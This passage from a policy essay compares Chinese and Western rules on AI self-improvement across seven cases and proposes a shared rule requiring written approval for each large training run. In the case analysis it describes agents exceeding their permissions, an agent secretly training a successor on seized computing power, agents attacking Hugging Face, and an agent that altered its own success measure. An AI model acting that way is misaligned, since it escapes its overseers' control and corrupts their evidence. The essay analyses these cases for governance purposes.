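| 4. Unauthorised change, small gain | Forbidden | Allowed | Below every threshold | A fault to block and repair |
| 5. Fivefold pace, every step approved | Allowed if people do a real share of the work and the models need them | Allowed | Halt (OpenAI); monitoring (Anthropic) | Allowed, with vigilance |
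| 6. Seems self-aware, improves nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | A warning in 2024 and 2025 |
| 7. AI tunes a downloaded model | Forbidden without a responsible person's approval | Allowed | Nobody bound | Risk noted, not forbidden |

None of the seven cases in the table is forbidden by all the texts. Read loosely, the clause forbids only a substantial improvement that nobody had approved or helped with, so it rules out none of the cases. That may explain why so many people could sign it.

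Cases 4 and 5 separate the texts most sharply. In case 4, an agent exceeds its permissions but hardly anything changes, so the Chinese documents and the strict clause prohibit its behaviour while the thresholds do not. In case 5, a great deal changes without anyone breaking a rule, so OpenAI has to halt, while China's framework only calls for vigilance.

That contrast depends on two choices. If Anthropic's policy represented the West instead of OpenAI's, nobody would have to stop in case 5. If "improve itself" means a substantial gain, the clause no longer applies to case 4, leaving only the Chinese documents against the behaviour. Whichever choices are made, the Western thresholds concern speed, while the Chinese duties concern permission.

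Case 3 is different because the main split is between two readings of the same clause. It also matters most in practice. A company could move from case 2 to case 3 in small, reasonable steps if it reviewed less often each time its reviews found nothing wrong.

Many of these verdicts are not binding on anyone. The exceptions come mainly from the companies' own thresholds, which the companies can rewrite, and from the Chinese policy on agents, which applies to case 4 and perhaps to case 3.

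The texts would agree much more closely if the agent in case 4 secretly trained a far better successor on computing power that nobody had given it. Even the loose reader of the clause would then call this a breach. TC260 would object to the stolen access, and OpenAI would treat it as a serious incident whether or not it also showed that the model had reached Critical. A laboratory that followed any one of the texts would try to stop it, though the reason would depend on the text.

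OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a limit that would make the columns differ more. On 30 November 2026 they wrote of "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit would eventually require the company in case 5 to stop, however carefully people had approved each step, because it would apply to how capable the models had become. The agent in case 4 would be no closer to the limit than before.

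### Comparisons that others have published

OhmyNews published a comparison of the American and Chinese approaches after version 3.0 came out. It argues that the debate in the US Congress over developer audits, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence focuses on how strong a model is, while China regulates what AI does. It concludes that both governments use the word "safeguard" but enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat.

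Cases 4 and 5 partly support this. The Chinese documents cover an agent's conduct even when the agent is weak, and OpenAI's threshold can be met even when an agent's conduct is perfect. But a fivefold pace is a measure of a whole company, so "how strong the model is" doesn't quite describe that threshold. TC260 also grades risk partly by a system's intelligence. OpenAI's July shutdown further blurs the contrast, because it was a response to what its agents did.

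OhmyNews also writes that TC260's list contains all the American catastrophic risks and adds others, such as threats to ideological security. This overstates the match on self-improvement, because the list includes that risk but has no counterpart to the American companies' measures of speed or to OpenAI's halt.

The Carnegie Endowment's conclusion that Chinese and American developers share a surprising consensus suggests otherwise, but it is based on the Chinese industry commitments of 2024. A company could probably honour all of those commitments in each of the seven cases.

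A Chinese newspaper has come closer than any of the three kinds of text to a rule for case 3. The Economic Observer's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), published in July, faults the regulatory proposals of OpenAI and Anthropic because they start from a model's abilities and catastrophic risk, without breaking the self-improvement loop into parts and controlling each one. It proposes five levels:

- Ordinary help with research needs no extra limits.
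- AI that optimises towards a fixed goal has to run in isolation and keep logs.
- AI that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure gets restricted resources and compulsory outside tests.
- AI that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits.
- Complete self-improvement may not, in principle, go ahead without supervision, and every experiment needs the strongest safeguards and a joint international evaluation.

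Under these levels, case 1 needs nothing, and case 2 needs outside tests or a licence. The essay would ban case 3, because agents that train successors for a year without review count as unsupervised development. A separate safeguard in the essay requires people to approve every major change, which would cover a larger version of case 4. Case 5 could still go ahead with a licence, because the levels depend on how much of the research AI does, not on how fast the research goes.

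The essay is a newspaper commentary and carries no official weight. Its Chinese writer claimed that no leading company had voluntarily slowed its research because of risk, which stopped being true within weeks, when OpenAI paused some of its training. The essay is still evidence against a simple division between East and West. On case 3, the writer reached the same answer as a strict reading of a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed together. That answer is stricter than either American company's thresholds.

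The essay's most useful idea is to split up evaluation so that no single system can propose a change, make it and judge the result. This would address the problem with Ma's agent, which changed its own measure of success. A person's approval would also mean more if the evidence came from a system that took no part in the work, but the Beijing clause does not restrict where the approver's information comes from.

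## What stands in the way of an official rule that both governments accept?

An official rule needs the agreement of both governments, whereas the Economic Observer's essayist could write a strict rule without anyone else's consent. By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. By the American account, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government appears to have issued a text that forbids self-improvement.

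### What the governments have agreed

The AI talks grew out of trade talks. On 20 September 2026, China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York to discuss tariffs, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular talks followed.

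Xi Jinping visited the White House four days after the New York talks. The fact sheet on his visit, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint, has only a few sentences on AI. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. The fact sheet doesn't mention self-improvement, automated research or any limit on what developers may build.

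It also records that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Donald Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's account is less enthusiastic and treats the term as an American choice. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China has not confirmed this.

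American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers reserve the term for systems that far surpass people. If a rule forbade a "super intelligence" to improve itself without permission, an American official could apply the rule to today's models, and a Chinese official could answer that no super intelligence exists yet. Negotiators would have to define the term or avoid it.

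The word "incident" is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would presumably qualify, but a laboratory would have no incident to report if its research became five times as fast and every step had been approved.

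The next exchange was also meant to cover more than incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release helps against misuse by customers, but a company can use a model to build the next one long before it releases either. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent also thought later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control. That topic is closer to self-improvement and overlaps with the Chinese rules on agents that exceed their permissions.

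Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific mechanism in that account. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. The November deadline had produced no rule on AI research.

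### How far each government will go

Around the time of the September summit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and rely on the Justice Department instead of new guardrails, according to The Business Times' *‘Thucydides Trap’, Taiwan warning and AI divide*. He insisted that China took the same view. Xi, however, spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and always keep it under human control, as he had in his July speech. In Shenzhen, Trump acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. But he promised to block any "globalist" regulation that could restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

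The Trump administration's main domestic response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Because the commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, a company could meet them while its agents trained one successor after another, as long as the auditor and the committee knew.

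The governments also disagree about where a rule should come from. Asked on 28 September whether a dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Both men might accept a rule that the two countries agreed between themselves and each applied at home, but Kratsios would not accept a treaty body with its own inspectors.

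### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Washington and Beijing have previously agreed on a rule about human control of AI. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. The Chinese account included the same point. The statement has no definitions, inspectors or penalties, but diplomats still treat it as an achievement.

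Part of the reason is that the commitment required neither side to give up anything. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and no government was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear war. A president who handed that decision to a machine would be less safe, whatever the other side did.

The decision is also a single event. A nuclear launch is rare and unmistakable, and very few people have the authority to order one. The sentence leaves plenty unclear, such as how far AI may shape the warnings and options that a president sees, but an official doesn't need a definition of "use" to know whether a launch has happened.

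Verification explains much less of the difference than one might expect. Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command system, so neither can check whether the other follows the Lima sentence. Each can still rely on the other to follow it, because breaking it would be foolish.

Trump and Xi could probably agree at their next meeting to a sentence in the same form, "People must keep control over decisions to build more capable AI systems," since both sides already use similar language. But research consists of a long series of decisions, most of them small. The monitor on Anthropic's internal platform has checked more than a billion actions by agents, and any of them might contribute to a better model. A company could claim that people controlled the decision to build a successor because its chief executive had approved the budget, even if nobody had examined the work since.

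Companies would also have an incentive to break the rule. A company that secretly dropped the human decisions would finish the five generations in the worked example ten months early. Its government might gain from the lead too, so neither country could rely on the other's self-interest to keep the rule, as it can with nuclear weapons.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting shows how quickly a shared commitment can weaken, even within military affairs. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act alone in "major military actions". These are different rules, since a drone that chooses its own route would break the first but probably not the second. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*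 (2026) places his version next to Xinhua's, in which Xi speaks only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Both governments published the same sentence in 2024, but this time the specific commitment came only from the American side.

The Lima form could still work for a narrower subject if AI research includes an act as distinct as a nuclear launch. Starting a very large training run comes closest. A company does it only a few times a year, and it is expensive enough that somebody has to decide to spend the money.

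### The obstacles

**Both sides want faster research.** Trump argued in Shenzhen that nothing should be allowed to destroy AI's potential for prosperity. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, argues that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog its rivals and will probably tighten the rules on agents while speeding up their development. An approval rule that left research as fast as before would fit that policy well, but a limit on speed would not.

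**Each government suspects the other's calls for restraint.** Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had made with 28 countries in July, and expected the United States to tighten its controls further. The American side is similarly suspicious of international rules, which Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control". Better wording would not easily remove these suspicions, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would in fact help whoever was ahead.

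**China treats American export controls as an AI risk.** TC260 lists foreign restrictions on chips among AI's inherent risks, while Washington regards them as a safety measure. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

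Export controls can slow self-improvement by limiting the chips available for experiments. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably object that the United States has already imposed one speed limit on China, and ask for chips in exchange for accepting a second. An American negotiator would answer that more chips would defeat the purpose. Such a trade is more likely to come up because He and Bessent ran the AI talks alongside the tariff talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

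**Outsiders can't see whether a person approved a step.** A foreign government might detect a large training run from its use of electricity and chips, but the approval is recorded only in the company's files. A company could also add the approval afterwards, or have a manager sign without reading. METR had months of access to Anthropic but could not publish much of what it saw, and no Chinese company has given an outside evaluator comparable access. Proposed solutions include on-site inspections, evaluators who work inside companies, tracking of chips, and trade penalties for countries that fail an audit. All of them require more trust or more intrusion than the two governments have accepted so far.

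Of these four obstacles, suspicion and the desire for speed apply mainly to rules on pace. They matter much less for a rule on authorisation, because a company loses little by forbidding its agents to act without permission. Such a rule still faces the problem of hidden approvals, and perhaps the dispute over chips, if China makes all cooperation on AI depend on settling that dispute.

### The case for trying anyway

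Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for a slower pace in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry" and proposed embedding outside evaluators in companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

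The proposal's strength is that each step makes the next easier. Evaluators inside American companies could show what evidence of human approval looks like before anyone asked a Chinese company to provide it. Coordination among American companies would then show that they were willing to slow down.

Amodei has critics in both the United States and China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, because a company could delay its own model when it saw a problem, as Meta had. The Chinese papers that called the American proposals a bid for dominance raised a more difficult objection, because Anthropic was proposing a slower pace while it was among the leading companies. Amodei's first step partly answers this objection, because an evaluator at Anthropic gives China information without requiring it to give anything up, but his second and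 third steps do not.

Chinese scholars disagree about how much to expect from diplomacy. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote after Trump's visit to Beijing in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising", and that the meeting had made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year but told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change relations in substance. Events since May give both views some support. Within six months the governments went from a general interest in AI to a dialogue and an incident channel, but the dispute over chips got worse over the same period.

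The DigiChina contributor gives a narrower reason for hope, that China has a real incentive to agree on practices to prevent misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication failures in a crisis. Self-improvement isn't on that list, but the concerns about cyberattacks and crisis communication could extend to it. An AI agent that seized computing power to train a successor would be breaking into somebody's computers, and a government that took the intrusion for an attack by the other side would want a way to ask them about it.

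### A draft rule

A minimal common rule could use the part of the Lima form that works, a single act that a person must decide, and apply it to large training runs:

> A company must not start a large training run for an AI system, or let an AI system start one, until a named senior person at the company has approved that run in writing. Each approval covers one run. If a run starts without approval, the company must stop it, keep the records and tell its government, which must tell the other government.

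This requirement is deliberately weak. It applies whether people or AI systems designed the run, so nobody has to work out how much of the research AI did, which even the company can hardly tell. Most laboratories probably meet it already, because few would spend so much money without a senior person's signature.

| Choice | What the draft does | Western support | Chinese support |
|---|---|---|---|
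| Which systems | Any system whose training uses more than an agreed amount of computing power | EU and Californian law both use such amounts | None in TC260's grading, which uses intelligence, setting and scale of use |
| What counts as improvement | A large run, whether or not the result turns out better | Partial: the companies' thresholds measure ability or speed | Partial: TC260 covers an agent that takes computing power without permission |
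| Whose approval | A named senior person at the company | OpenAI's framework, which leaves decisions to its leadership | TC260's advice that people approve high-risk operations; company ethics committees |
| How often | Once for each run | OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases before continuing frontier training | Partial: ethics committees review projects in advance, but perhaps only once |
| What follows | Stop the run, keep records, notify | OpenAI's halt at Critical, though Anthropic's policy has no equivalent | The 2026 policy on agents: detect, block and recover |

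The scientists' statement supports the first choice, since the signatories wanted governments to register training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶. For a shared rule, the two governments would have to agree on a number and raise it as chips improved.

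The draft uses computing power because a person has to approve a run before it starts, when nobody knows how capable the result will be. Computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and the Beijing clause, with its "similar or greater abilities", addresses the danger more directly. The draft also misses small runs that make a model much better at research. A company could split a large run into several small ones, so the rule would have to count connected runs together.

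The scientists' clause doesn't specify whose approval counts, and the Chinese policy on agents gives the final decision to the user. The draft gives it to someone who answers for the company. A stricter rule would require a government permit. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders came close to proposing this on 30 November, when they asked for limits that developers could not exceed without showing adequate safeguards. Chinese regulators could probably issue such permits more easily than American regulators could, because Trump opposes new controls.

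Because the draft requires one approval per run, it forbids a year-long programme in which agents train one successor after another, as long as each successor needs a large run. In the worked example, the company would need five signatures in 29 months, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully. The draft leaves a small unauthorised change to be handled by the Chinese rules on agents and the companies' own security. Someone tuning a downloaded model at home would fall far below the limit.

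This rule would still allow a fivefold pace if every step were approved. To limit speed, the two governments could add a waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants between training a model and using it for research on more capable ones. If only the newest model could work on its successor, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's threshold both give reasons for such a limit. On the Chinese side, the only support is TC260's concern about speed, and no existing duty requires a limit. A waiting period would also revive the arguments over who is ahead, so it should probably be a separate rule, so that its failure would not undo the first.

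The two countries would apply the draft through different kinds of rules. China could write it into the mandatory standard on agent safety that it is preparing, if that standard covers agents inside laboratories. The closest American equivalent is the White House accord. Its auditors could check for signatures, but its signatories can leave whenever they like. Beijing might well object to a binding rule for its companies if Anthropic and OpenAI faced only a voluntary one. Congress could remove that objection by passing a law, though Trump would have to sign it.

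The two governments could take a smaller first step without a new law. They have an incident channel but have not defined an incident, and they could start by agreeing that an unapproved training run by an AI system counts as one. Each government would still have to learn of the run from its own companies and be willing to admit it to a rival. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
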